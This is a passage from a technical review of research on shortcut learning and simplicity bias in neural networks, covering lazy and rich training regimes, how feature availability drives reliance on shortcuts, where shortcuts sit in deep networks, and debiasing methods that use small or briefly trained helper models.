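Morwani and colleagues also proved a theorem for the lazy regime, in which an infinitely wide network behaves like a kernel method. The data resemble those in the main theorem. The linear input is γ or −γ, and every other input is 1 or −1 in positive examples and 0 in negative ones. If there are enough inputs, and γ is at least 7 but small compared with the square root of the number of inputs, the classifier with the largest margin for this kernel predicts the label from the linear input alone. An attacker can flip the prediction by changing that input by an amount proportional to γ. A classifier that used all the other inputs could withstand much larger changes.

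The results in the lazy regime are weaker on the other image datasets. On Imagenette, swapping everything outside 15 directions lowered accuracy by almost 12 percentage points. On Waterbirds, it changed 20.74% of predicted labels, although accuracy had fallen by less than a point in the earlier version of the test. These two figures may be compatible because the reported accuracy weights each combination of bird and background by its share of the training data. Pictures in which bird and background conflict therefore count for very little, and many of the changed labels could have been on such pictures.

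The contrast between the regimes also concerns only the first weight matrix. Morwani and colleagues did not measure the effective rank of the embeddings, which Huh's team had found to fall with depth. In runs with more layers, the effective rank of the weight matrices still fell during training, but less in the early layers.

The high rank of lazy networks may not last either. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, trained a ReLU network with five inputs and 100 hidden units on a small regression task, using slight weight decay. With small starting weights, the effective rank of the first weight matrix dropped within 1,000 epochs. With large starting weights, the network fitted the data after about 1,000 epochs, but the effective rank was still at its full value of 5 and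 fell only after about ten million epochs. "High rank in the lazy regime" therefore describes networks when training normally stops. The heads in the photograph experiments, for example, trained for 20,000 steps, or 100,000 on ImageNet.

### What a second model learned from the rest

To test whether the ignored part of the input was useful, Morwani and colleagues removed the chosen directions from every input and trained a second head on what was left. The accuracies in the rich regime, in percent, were:

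| Data | Original head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette | 93.35 | 91.35 |
| Waterbirds | 90.29 | 89.92 |
| Imagenette | 79.67 | 71.93 |
| ImageNet | 72.02 | 69.63 |

The original heads had clearly left a lot of useful information unused. The evidence for this was weakest on Imagenette, where the second head lost almost 8 points. In the lazy regime, the second heads lost 3 points or less on all four data sets.

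It is less clear that the second head used different features. On binary Imagenette, two heads that differed only in their random starting points shared 96% of their mistakes, measured as a percentage of the mistakes made by the head with fewer. The original and second heads shared 79%. On Waterbirds, the figures were 97% and 85%. The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent given the label, so removing one input removes a whole feature. But ResNet features overlap heavily. The background of a picture, for example, may affect hundreds of them, so removing a few directions could leave most of the information about the background in place.

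Waterbirds would have been a good dataset for checking this because its shortcut, the background, is known. But Morwani and colleagues reported only weighted accuracy, which gives little weight to pictures with conflicting backgrounds. A head could score well on this measure by relying entirely on the background or by relying on the bird. Their results therefore show that the heads used a few directions and left others unused, but not that the directions they used carried the shortcut.

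Averaging the scores of the original and second heads made the classifier more robust to random noise added to the ResNet features than averaging two ordinary heads did. The test did not change backgrounds or any other shortcut, so it is only indirect evidence that a second head would help when a shortcut fails.

### Data that no linear boundary separates

All earlier proofs in this line of work depend on a feature that separates the classes linearly. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) dropped this assumption in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*. They studied networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights, replacing ReLU with an almost identical function that has no sharp corner.

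While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero for every input. The hidden units then have almost no influence on one another, and each follows the same function of its own direction v:

G(v) = average over the training examples of ½ · y · ReLU(v · x),

where y is the label, 1 or −1. G is large and positive if a unit pointing in direction v responds mostly to positive examples, and large and negative if it responds mostly to negative ones. Units turn toward directions where G is more extreme, and their weights grow exponentially at a rate equal to the size of G.

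Small differences in this growth rate can produce large differences in size. Suppose two units start at the same size and one grows at 80% of the other's rate. The faster unit is about 6 times as large as the slower one once it has grown 10,000-fold, and about 40 times as large once it has grown 100-million-fold. Smaller starting weights leave room for more growth, so the faster-growing units dominate more.

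Tsoy and Konstantinov proved that, with small enough starting weights, each unit either ends up pointing in one of the directions where G is most extreme or stays negligible. The number of these directions depends on the data, so a wider network doesn't use more of them. If no training example is nearly perpendicular to any of these directions, the pattern lasts until the weights reach ordinary size, and the network behaves like a much smaller one. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) describes the same early phase for regression. The units cover all directions at the start, but by the end of the phase the weights represent only a few.

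Their main example uses a version of the four-cluster cross on which the leaky ReLU networks in Frei's theorem failed, but with tight clusters. Here the most extreme directions of G are the four arms of the cross. A network with units along all four arms can classify the clusters correctly with a first weight matrix of rank two.

Width does matter for finding the directions. When the clusters are very tight, the guaranteed probability that a network with m hidden units captures all four is close to

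(1 − (3/4)^m)⁴.

This is about 22% for a network with four units, the number in the small network that represents the solution, and about 99% for one with 20. With more units, it is more likely that each arm has at least one unit that starts in a position to turn toward it.

Tsoy and Konstantinov argue that the bias becomes extreme at the end of training, when the network keeps only the directions it learned at the beginning. This argument depends on an assumption about where a four-unit network converges, which they supported with simulations and a partial proof. In a separate check with 4,096 hidden units and two inputs, almost all the units lined up along four directions. This confirms that the units cluster, but it isn't evidence about rank, because a weight matrix with two inputs can't have a rank above two.

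If training keeps strengthening the features it selected early, a network trained to a very small loss should be harder to adapt to a task where the simple feature fails. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested this by training a much deeper network, ResNet-18, on collages of digits and photographs in ten matching pairs. At intervals during training, they froze the network, computed its embeddings of collages that paired digits and photographs at random, and trained a linear classifier on those embeddings to recognize the photograph.

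The classifier's accuracy peaked at about 45%, whereas the same training recipe on photographs alone gave about 90%. With slight regularization, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Without regularization it didn't fall, but the classifier needed weights about 50 times as large. The embeddings therefore still contained information about the photographs late in training, but it had become very small relative to the information about the digits. Such embeddings could have a low effective rank but a high strict rank, though Tsoy and Konstantinov did not measure either. The experiment also does not separate the effect of a small loss from the effect of longer training.

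They suggest stopping training early or training in a lazier regime, so that the network keeps more of its random initial features. The second idea may have a limit. Morwani and colleagues' lazy heads kept high-rank weights, which a new classifier might be able to exploit, but the heads' own outputs still depended on only a few directions. A lazier network may therefore rely on the shortcut no less, but be easier to retrain once someone notices it.

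## Linear, shallow and deep networks given the same two features

The networks trained on slabs and collages ignored the harder feature almost completely, so those experiments could not show whether extra layers strengthen the preference for the easier one. Hermann and colleagues designed a task in which the strength of this preference can vary. Every input contains a shortcut feature and a core feature, neither of which predicts the label perfectly. They can change how well a feature predicts the label without changing how easy it is to extract, and vice versa. They trained linear, shallow and deep networks on the same data.

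### Setting predictivity and availability separately

Each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Each number follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean μy, so it tends to be positive in one class and negative in the other. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. A mean of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a mean of 1.04 gives 0.85. Within each class, the two numbers have a correlation of 0.6.

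To build the input, Hermann and colleagues multiply each number by an amplification factor α, place the result along a random direction w in a 100-dimensional space, and add the two vectors:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c.

They set a feature's availability mainly by amplifying it, which scales its signal and noise equally and so leaves its predictivity unchanged. Only the ratio of the two features' amplification factors matters, and the shortcut's factor was always at least as large as the core feature's.

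The core feature's predictivity was fixed at 0.9, and the shortcut's was never higher. Each network trained on 3,200 examples for 100 epochs with squared error. The default was a ReLU network of depth 8 and width 128. Results are averages over ten runs.

### Measuring reliance against the best classifier

The best classifier usually uses both features because they share some of their noise. With a within-class correlation of 0.6, its weights are proportional to μ_s − 0.6μ_c for the shortcut and μ_c − 0.6μ_s for the core feature. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, these expressions equal 0.27 and 0.66. This classifier is 90.7% accurate, compared with 90% for the core feature alone, which justifies only a modest use of the shortcut. The best weight on the shortcut is zero at a shortcut predictivity of about 0.78 and negative below that, because the shortcut is then more useful for cancelling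 the core feature's noise than as evidence about the label.

To find out what a trained network uses, Hermann and colleagues test it on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. With the network's answers ŷ written as 1 or −1, their measure is

reliance = |average of ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ · sign(z_c)|.

Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the best classifier's. In the example with predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the best classifier's reliance is about −0.67, so a network that used both features equally would have a bias of about 0.67.

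### What nonlinearity and depth changed

When the two features were equally predictive, the default network preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification, it also preferred a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. One network that Hermann and colleagues show in detail had a bias of 0.53, about a quarter of the distance between using only the core feature and using only the shortcut. The pattern was similar with within-class correlations of 0.4 and 0.8.

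The bias of ReLU networks grew with depth when the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature and had a predictivity of 0.85.

The bias did not require depth, since networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units also favored the more available feature. Linear networks stayed close to the best classifier across a range of amplifications and predictivities. When the features were equally predictive and the networks had the same initial weights and data, the ReLU and tanh networks were again more biased than the linear one.

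The result for linear networks is limited evidence about their bias, because a fully trained linear network can show almost none in this task. The best classifier is linear, and fitting a linear function to the labels by least squares finds its direction. Amplifying a feature 64 times doesn't change the fitted function, because the feature's weight becomes 64 times smaller. But a network with one hidden ReLU layer can represent the same rule with two units, as ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x), so lack of capacity can't explain why it is biased.

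Training time might explain some of the measured bias. In a linear model with no hidden layers, gradient descent learns a feature at a speed proportional to the square of its amplification, so a 64-fold difference in amplification produces a 4,096-fold difference in speed. All the networks trained for 100 epochs. Longer training could reduce the bias by different amounts in shallow and deep networks.

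Hermann and colleagues also made the core feature less available by nesting it, which means passing it through several random tanh layers before adding it to the input. The networks again preferred the shortcut, which had less nesting. This is weaker evidence of a bias, because the best classifier in this comparison received the hidden numbers directly. A network would therefore count as biased even if it relied on the shortcut only because it could not learn to undo the nesting from the training data.

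### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the difference between linear and ReLU networks. They treat a very wide network with one hidden layer as a kernel method, as in the lazy regime. The function the network learns is then a combination of basic patterns, called the kernel's eigenfunctions. For two small clusters of inputs, one per class, the linear kernel has one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue, while their approximation of the ReLU kernel has two.

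They then rescale one feature slightly and calculate how much the shape of the fitted function changes. In the linear case the function is always a multiple of the same pattern, so rescaling a feature changes its size but not its shape. In the ReLU case, rescaling can alter the balance between the two patterns. Writing a for a feature's availability, they derive

difference in sensitivity = C · (a_s²μ_s² − a_c²μ_c²),

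where C is positive. They interpret a positive difference as greater reliance on the shortcut and a negative one as greater reliance on the core feature.

Suppose the shortcut has a mean of 0.5, and the core feature has a mean of 1 and an availability of 1. With the variance of 1 used in the experiments, the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.69 and the core feature 0.84.

| Shortcut availability | a²μ² for the shortcut | a²μ² for the core feature | Greater sensitivity |
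|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | Core |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 1 | Core |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | Shortcut |

The core feature's higher predictivity therefore outweighs the shortcut's greater availability at 1.5 but not at 4. When two features have equal means, the formula always favours the more available one.

This matches the direction of the experimental results, but several assumptions limit what it explains. The derivation lets the variance within each class shrink toward zero. In that limit, both features predict the label perfectly, whatever their means, and the formula depends only on the product aμ, the feature's distance from zero at the class means, so it can't really separate predictivity from availability. The derivation also approximates the kernel. Even the exact kernel strictly describes a wide network that trains only its output weights, because the full tangent kernel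 has an additional term.

Hermann and colleagues checked the approximation by fitting 50 examples with the exact version of this kernel, and the bias was in the same direction. But the standard deviation within each class was only 0.01, so the check did not cover overlapping classes.

The predicted effect is also extremely small. The two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative. The alignment between the old and new functions is 1 when they have the same shape. When the two features have equal values of a²μ², doubling one of them lowers this alignment by only about two parts in ten million.

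A difference in the ninth derivative may not measure reliance at all. In the last row of the table, halving the shortcut changes the function more than halving the core feature does, but doubling the shortcut changes it less than doubling the core feature does. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the bias is inevitable in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their experiments are better evidence for this bias than the theorem is, but the experiments do not show that it is inevitable.

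### Linear networks when most examples carry the shortcut

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about linear networks in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. In their data, most examples of each class form a cluster that has the shortcut, and a few form a separate cluster without it. They call the assumption that examples within a cluster vary very little "somewhat risky", because real images of one kind vary a great deal.

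If the cluster means are at right angles, a linear network trained with squared error gives the direction of each cluster a weight of size

πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the length of its mean and v is the average variance within clusters. Take a cluster with 45% of the examples and another with 5%, both with m = 1. Without any variance, both weights are 1. With a variance of 0.5, they are 0.47 and 0.09, so the large cluster influences the output about five times as strongly. A new example from the small cluster is then much more likely to fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

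Lim and colleagues saw the same dependence on variance in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Its decision boundary tilted toward the larger clusters when the clusters were spread out, but did not move when they were tight.

The two papers are compatible because they address different questions. The weights in Lim and colleagues' formula are those of the best linear fit to the training distribution, so the network relies on the shortcut as much as the data justify for a linear model. Hermann and colleagues subtract this kind of reliance and count only the excess as bias. A linear network can therefore rely heavily on a shortcut, and fail when conditions change, without being biased by their measure.

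### Object size, backgrounds and smiles

To test whether availability also matters in images, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions. The shortcut feature set the circle's colour and the core feature set the square's. They made the circle one to five times as large as the square and trained ResNet-18 from random weights. When the two colours were equally predictive, the bias toward the circle grew with its size. With the circle four times as large as the square, the network remained biased toward it even when its colour was less predictive than the square's.

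This may be why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does. In a Waterbirds experiment, Hermann and colleagues fixed the predictivity of the bird at 0.99 and varied that of the background. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18 got better at classifying birds on matching backgrounds and much worse on conflicting ones. The best classifier would have changed far less.

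They repeated the experiment on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled by attribute. The task was to predict the label "Attractive", and "Smiling" was the other feature. The network again responded much more strongly than the best classifier would to how well "Smiling" predicted the label.

However, the best classifier in these comparisons is given both attributes of every image, whereas the network has to infer them from pixels. The Waterbirds network had only 1,200 training images and may not have learned to recognize the birds anywhere near 99% of the time. If so, relying more heavily on the background might have been sensible. The experiment shows that predictivity alone can't explain the network's behavior, but the network's extra reliance on the background, relative to the best classifier, combines a preference for the background with difficulty recognizing the bird.

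Changing the pictures directly gives clearer evidence about availability. Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird, removed patches of background, turned the background grey, blurred it or added noise to it. These changes made the networks rely more on the bird, as measured by their accuracy on pictures where the bird and the background conflicted. Maps of the most influential pixels also showed that a network trained on large birds relied mostly on the bird, while one trained on smaller birds relied mostly on the background.

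A frozen ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, was also sensitive to these changes, although pretraining helped. The team trained only a new final layer, a linear classifier. Although it was linear, it still responded to the background's availability. The pretrained layers had already determined how prominent the bird and the background were in its input.

Lim and colleagues instead measured availability in real images by how closely a set of labels lines up with the strongest eigenfunctions of a network's kernel. For a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, labels based on the shortcut lined up better than the true labels. But they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions, so this result partly follows from how they chose the labels. Their test on handwritten digits avoids this problem because they added the shortcut themselves, as a patch in the corner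 of the image. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the patch's measured availability rose as they enlarged it from one pixel to a seven-by-seven square.

### Where the shortcut sits in a deep network

If depth increases shortcut bias, the layers may contribute to it in different ways. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured this by training some layers on clean data and others on data with a shortcut. They used three shortcuts:

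- a handwritten digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, which matched the class
- the background in Waterbirds
- gender in CelebA, where the task was to tell blond from non-blond hair

In the most extreme version, 127 of every 128 training images followed the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer. They trained a complete network on clean data, and alongside it a second network that shared some of its blocks but trained the others on shortcut data. They also repeated this with the two datasets swapped. They tested all the networks on clean images.

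Two comparisons separate the effects. The first uses a network with early blocks from clean training and later blocks from shortcut training. If it makes fewer errors than a network trained entirely on shortcut data, the early blocks of the shortcut network must have encoded the shortcut in a way that led later blocks to use it. The second network has the reverse arrangement. If it makes more errors than a network trained entirely on clean data, its early blocks have lost something about the core feature. Tsoy and Konstantinov call the first effect encoding and the second forgetting.

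The table gives the percentage of the extra errors that each additional block accounted for in a ResNet-18 initialized with ImageNet weights.

| Process and data | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, CIFAR-10 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Encoding, Waterbirds | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Encoding, CelebA | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
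| Forgetting, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
| Forgetting, CelebA | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

Encoding came before forgetting in all four architectures tested, including a vision transformer. The last block accounted for between 67% and 88% of the forgetting. How early encoding happened depended on the shortcut. The transformer encoded the corner digit mostly in its second and third blocks, while every architecture encoded gender mostly in its fifth. No single block explained the whole effect, and the contributions of blocks tested one at a time did not add up to the total, so the layers must interact.

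The large share of forgetting in the last block means that most of the damage was easy to repair. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 4.3% for the clean ResNet-18 and 25.3% for the shortcut network. The figures in the table imply that training only the last layer on clean data reduced the shortcut network's error rate to about 9%. Its embeddings therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognize the objects, but its original last layer used that information poorly.

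Clean early blocks gave even stronger protection. When the first five blocks were trained on clean data and only the last layer on shortcut data, the network did about as well on clean images as an entirely clean one. On images where the digit always indicated the class, its error rate was still 4.2%, compared with 0.3% for the shortcut network, so its last layer had learned almost nothing from the digit. Like the classifier on the frozen ResNet-50, this last layer is linear, and its use of the shortcut depended on the layers below it.

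Networks trained from random weights followed the same order, though their shortcut learning was usually worse. On CIFAR-10 with the strong digit, the shortcut version of ResNet-18 had an error rate of 48.4% instead of 25.3%. An earlier study, *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, also identified forgetting as a main cause of lost accuracy. It found that shortcuts affected deeper layers more when they appeared in every image of a class than when they appeared in only some.

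### Whether low rank explains the effect of depth

Adding layers strengthened the shortcut bias in Hermann and colleagues' ReLU networks and lowered the effective rank of embeddings in Huh and colleagues' experiments. These results do not establish that the fall in rank causes the bias, because none of the experiments in this section measured rank or changed it while holding the depth fixed.

Low rank could plausibly matter in Hermann and colleagues' task. The inputs have 100 coordinates but all lie in a plane, because each is a weighted sum of two fixed directions. With equal amplification and predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the effective rank of the input data is about 1.7 (using the definition with the exponential). Amplifying the shortcut 64 times as much as the core feature reduces it to about 1.06. Nearly all the variation then lies along the shortcut's direction, so a network that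 compressed its inputs to their main direction would keep the shortcut and lose most of what the core feature adds. In this task, pressure toward low rank and a preference for the more available feature would look the same.

Deep linear networks could help to separate them. Huh and colleagues found that effective rank also fell with depth in linear networks, but Hermann and colleagues compared depths only in ReLU networks. If linear networks stayed close to the best classifier on this task as depth increased and the rank of their embeddings fell, low rank alone would not be enough to cause the bias. If they became more biased, low rank would be a stronger candidate, though the extra layers would also have changed how fast the networks learned each feature.

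In the layer study, a new last layer could still recover most of the lost accuracy, which is one reason to doubt that low rank simply removes the core feature. However, as in Tsoy and Konstantinov's earlier test on collages, the core feature could have been confined to directions with little variation, which would be consistent with a low effective rank.

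## Low-capacity networks used to detect shortcuts

Linear networks stayed close to the best classifier in Hermann and colleagues' task. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), however, expect linear networks to learn shortcuts, and use them for that reason in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*. They argue that object recognition took evolution millions of years and has occupied engineers for decades, so a trivial solution that seems to work is probably too good to be true. A network that can find only trivial solutions should therefore learn the shortcuts in a data set and little else.

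They call this a low-capacity network, but its main limit is that it is linear. In most of their experiments, it has one convolutional layer, which slides small filters over the image, and one classification layer. The convolutional layer has a linear activation, so the two layers are equivalent to a single matrix. In the remaining experiment, they use softmax regression, a linear classifier with no hidden layers. Their results therefore concern linear classifiers and may not hold for tiny nonlinear networks.

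### High accuracy as a warning sign

Dagaev and colleagues first tested whether a linear classifier could reveal that a data set contains a shortcut. In colored MNIST, each handwritten digit has a color that goes with its class. In their stylized version of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, each class has its own artistic style and so its own texture. They trained a linear and a deep network on each data set, then tested both on ordinary images without the shortcut. The accuracies, in percent, were:

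| Data and network | Trained and tested without the shortcut | Trained and tested with it | Trained with it, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, softmax regression | 90.8 | 97.0 | 61.7 |
| MNIST, ResNet-56 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 38.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, linear network | 8.5 | 70.1 | 0.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10-layer ResNet | 41.4 | 88.0 | 0.5 |

On colored MNIST, the linear classifier learned the color easily, but the deep network lost more when the color was gone. Its accuracy fell by 61.5 percentage points, compared with 35.3 for the linear classifier. On Tiny ImageNet, both networks fell to about the level of chance, which is 0.5%. (The paper's main text gives 8.5% and 41.4% for this last test, but in its appendix those figures belong to networks trained on ordinary images.)

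The Tiny ImageNet result probably exaggerates the effect of the shortcut. Networks trained on ordinary photographs scored only 1.3% and 2.2% on stylized ones, so the styling changed much more about the images than the texture cue. A network trained on stylized images could fail on ordinary ones partly because the two kinds look so different.

Dagaev and colleagues treat a small gap between the linear and the deep network as the warning sign of a shortcut. The gap was 2.9 points on colored MNIST, but it was only 8.8 points on plain digits, which have no shortcut. The gap is small there because a linear classifier can already recognize most handwritten digits. By the definition used here, softmax regression isn't a low-capacity network for MNIST, since it learns much of the core feature. The sign is much clearer on Tiny ImageNet, where a linear classifier should not be able to sort photographs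 into 200 classes with 70% accuracy. Someone with a new data set would have no version without the shortcut for comparison, so they would have to judge what a linear classifier ought to score.

### Giving easy images less weight

The same linear network can help to train a deep one. Dagaev and colleagues train the linear network first and record the probability p that it gives to the correct label of each training image. The image's weight is

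w = 1 − p.

They divide each weight by the sum of the weights in its batch and multiply the image's loss by the result. Images that the linear network classifies confidently and correctly then have little influence on the deep network. In a batch of four images, two of which contain a shortcut, the weights might be:

| Image | p | w | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2% |
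| Shortcut | 0.96 | 0.04 | 4% |
| No shortcut | 0.60 | 0.40 | 42% |
| No shortcut | 0.50 | 0.50 | 52% |

In ordinary training, the two shortcut images would have half of the influence. Here they have about 6%.

The team tested this on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with two shortcuts. The first was a line of three pixels in the top left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The second was faint noise over the whole image, with a different fixed pattern for each class. Each shortcut appeared in 30% of the training images. The deep networks were ResNet-56 and VGG-11.

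After ordinary training, the deep networks did very well on test images with the usual shortcut and poorly on images with the other class's shortcut. With the linear network's weights, accuracy was similarly high on both kinds of image and on images with no shortcut, although it fell slightly on images with the usual shortcut.

For comparison, the team also computed weights from a deep network of the same kind as the one they were training, then checked how well each set of weights separated shortcut images from the rest. For the colored line, the linear network's weights classified 91.5% of images correctly and the deep network's weights 70.0%. Because 70% of the images had no shortcut, the deep network's weights did no better than labeling every image "no shortcut". The results for the noise pattern were almost the same, at 90.4% and 70.0%.

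The likely reason is that a fully trained deep network is confident about nearly all its training images, whether or not they contain a shortcut. The comparison doesn't show that the helper network has to be small, because it didn't include a deep network trained only briefly.

### When the linear network learns too much or too little

The method should help less when a linear classifier can learn the core feature, because the method then also reduces the weight of images that are useful for learning that feature. Consistent with this, Dagaev and colleagues found a smaller benefit for class pairs that a deep network classified easily, such as frogs and ships.

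The measure of benefit may explain part of this. It is the sum of the changes in log-odds, log(a/(1 − a)) for accuracy a, on images with a misleading shortcut and images with none. On this scale, a fall from 99% to 98% counts about eleven times as much as a fall from 80% to 79%. Small losses therefore count for more on easy pairs, although small gains at high accuracy do too.

It is also hard to predict what a given network will learn easily. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, ranked pairs of image classes by difficulty for several kinds of model. The rankings agreed only partly, and the distance between the average images of two classes barely predicted how difficult the pair was for a deep network. An experimenter therefore can't safely choose the helper network by looking at the data or testing a different model.

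The opposite failure occurs when a shortcut is too complex for the helper to learn. Suppose two corner pixels have the same color in one class and different colors in the other, with every color equally common in both corners. Neither pixel alone carries information about the class, so a linear classifier can't use this shortcut, but a deep network can. Both of Dagaev and colleagues' shortcuts were fixed patterns in fixed positions, which a linear classifier can learn easily.

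Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, concede that some shortcuts may be complex, but expect these to do less harm because networks are less likely to learn them. One of their digit experiments fits this expectation. When the background color usually matched the digit, removing this correlation lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 95.5% to 67.8%. When pairs of colored stripes replaced background color as the shortcut, accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 88.8%. The two results are only loosely comparable because the stripe version grouped the digits into four classes instead of ten.

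### Small models in language tasks

*Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar idea on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a large data set for this task, sentence pairs that share many words are often labeled as implications, and a "not" in the second sentence often goes with a contradiction. The small model was TinyBERT, which has two layers and 4 million parameters, and the main model was BERT-base, which has 110 million. Both are transformers that had already been trained on ordinary text.

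TinyBERT reached 67% accuracy on MNLI, compared with about 84% for BERT-base. The HANS test set contains sentence pairs that share many words, whether or not the first sentence implies the second. TinyBERT correctly classified 99.8% of the HANS pairs with an implication but only 0.4% of those without one, so it relied almost completely on shared words. BERT-base scored 98.1% and 26.7%, so it also relied heavily on them.

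Sanh and colleagues did not reweight examples directly. During training, they added TinyBERT's fixed scores to those of the main model and penalized the errors of the sum. With two classes, the pull on the main model's score m for the correct answer is

1 − σ(w + m),

where w is the small model's score for that answer and σ turns a score into a probability. If m is 0, the pull is 0.02 when the small model is confidently right (w = 4), 0.5 when it is undecided (w = 0) and 0.98 when it is confidently wrong (w = −4). The main model therefore learns mostly from the small model's mistakes.

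This raised BERT-base's accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on the HANS pairs where the first sentence does not imply the second. But accuracy on the pairs where it does fell from 98.1% to 81.1%, so part of the change was a general shift away from answering "implies". Average accuracy over the two halves of the test rose from about 62% to 69%. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples fell by 3 points.

The results depended heavily on the size of the small helper model. With a helper of 41 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on pairs without an implication but only 3% on pairs with one. It scored 28% on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%. The larger helper had learned much of the real task, which the main model then learned to avoid.

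Clark and colleagues ran into the same problem. When they trained a smaller model alone, froze it and then trained a larger one alongside it, the larger model always did badly, sometimes close to chance. The small models they had chosen performed well on their own and learned far more than the shortcut. They instead trained both models together, encouraging the small model to handle the simple patterns and adding a constraint that discouraged the two from using the same information. This helped on several tasks, but on animal photographs with misleading backgrounds it raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.0%. A method that was given information about the background in advance reached 87.7%.

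### Full-size networks as helpers

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) points out that a full-size model can also serve as the helper if it is trained on few examples. Utama and colleagues trained a helper the size of BERT-base on 2,000 MNLI examples, and Sanh and colleagues list the result beside their own. The main model trained with this helper scored 55.2% on HANS pairs without an implication and 86.1% on pairs with one, about as well as the main model trained with the smaller TinyBERT.

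Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, rely on what a full-size network learns easily. They train two networks at the same time and give the helper a loss that favors examples it already gets right:

(1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability of the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies an example's pull by p^q. If q is 0.5, an example with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its pull, and one with p = 0.01 keeps only 10%. The helper therefore commits to whatever it learned first. In the main network, each example's weight is the helper's loss divided by the sum of the two networks' losses. On a version of colored MNIST in which color matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, this raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4% on test images where color and digit were unrelated.

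Another of their experiments shows a limit of all these methods. A helper network detects features that are easy to learn, but only knowledge of the task can establish whether such a feature is a shortcut. They trained networks on colored MNIST with the digit as the label, then on the same images with the color as the label. With digit labels, the link between color and digit lowered accuracy on test images without that link from 96.4% to 50.3%. With color labels, accuracy stayed at almost 100%. Color is equally easy to learn in both cases, but it is a shortcut when the label is the digit and the core feature when the label is the color.

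Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use an even simpler procedure. They train a network briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second network of the same architecture with those examples repeated many times. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the group of test examples where each method did worst:

| Data | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice |
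|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 |
| CelebA (blond or not) | 47.2 | 81.1 |
| MNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 57.4 | 69.3 |

On Waterbirds, ordinary training handled waterbirds on land worst. They made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the first network's mistakes, and the network misclassified 87.5% of them. It also misclassified many waterbirds on water, where the background is helpful, probably because waterbirds of any kind were rare in the data. Leaving these images out of the list of mistakes lowered the final accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so the method corrects for rare labels as well as for shortcuts.

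This method limits the length of the first training run instead of the size of the network. On Waterbirds, results were good when that run lasted 40 to 60 epochs and worse when it was much shorter or longer. To find the right length, Liu and colleagues needed some validation images with both bird and background labeled, so tuning the method this way requires knowing about the shortcut. When they tuned it for average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group fell to 62.5%, below the figure for ordinary training in the table.

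The procedure also works only if the network learns the shortcut before the core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) prove versions of this ordering for simplified data.

### Tests where few examples contain a shortcut

In most of the data sets used to test these methods, nearly every training example contains a shortcut. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that this is unrealistic. They varied how many images in colored MNIST had an informative color, then compared ordinary training with Nam and colleagues' method. The accuracies on balanced test images, in percent, were:

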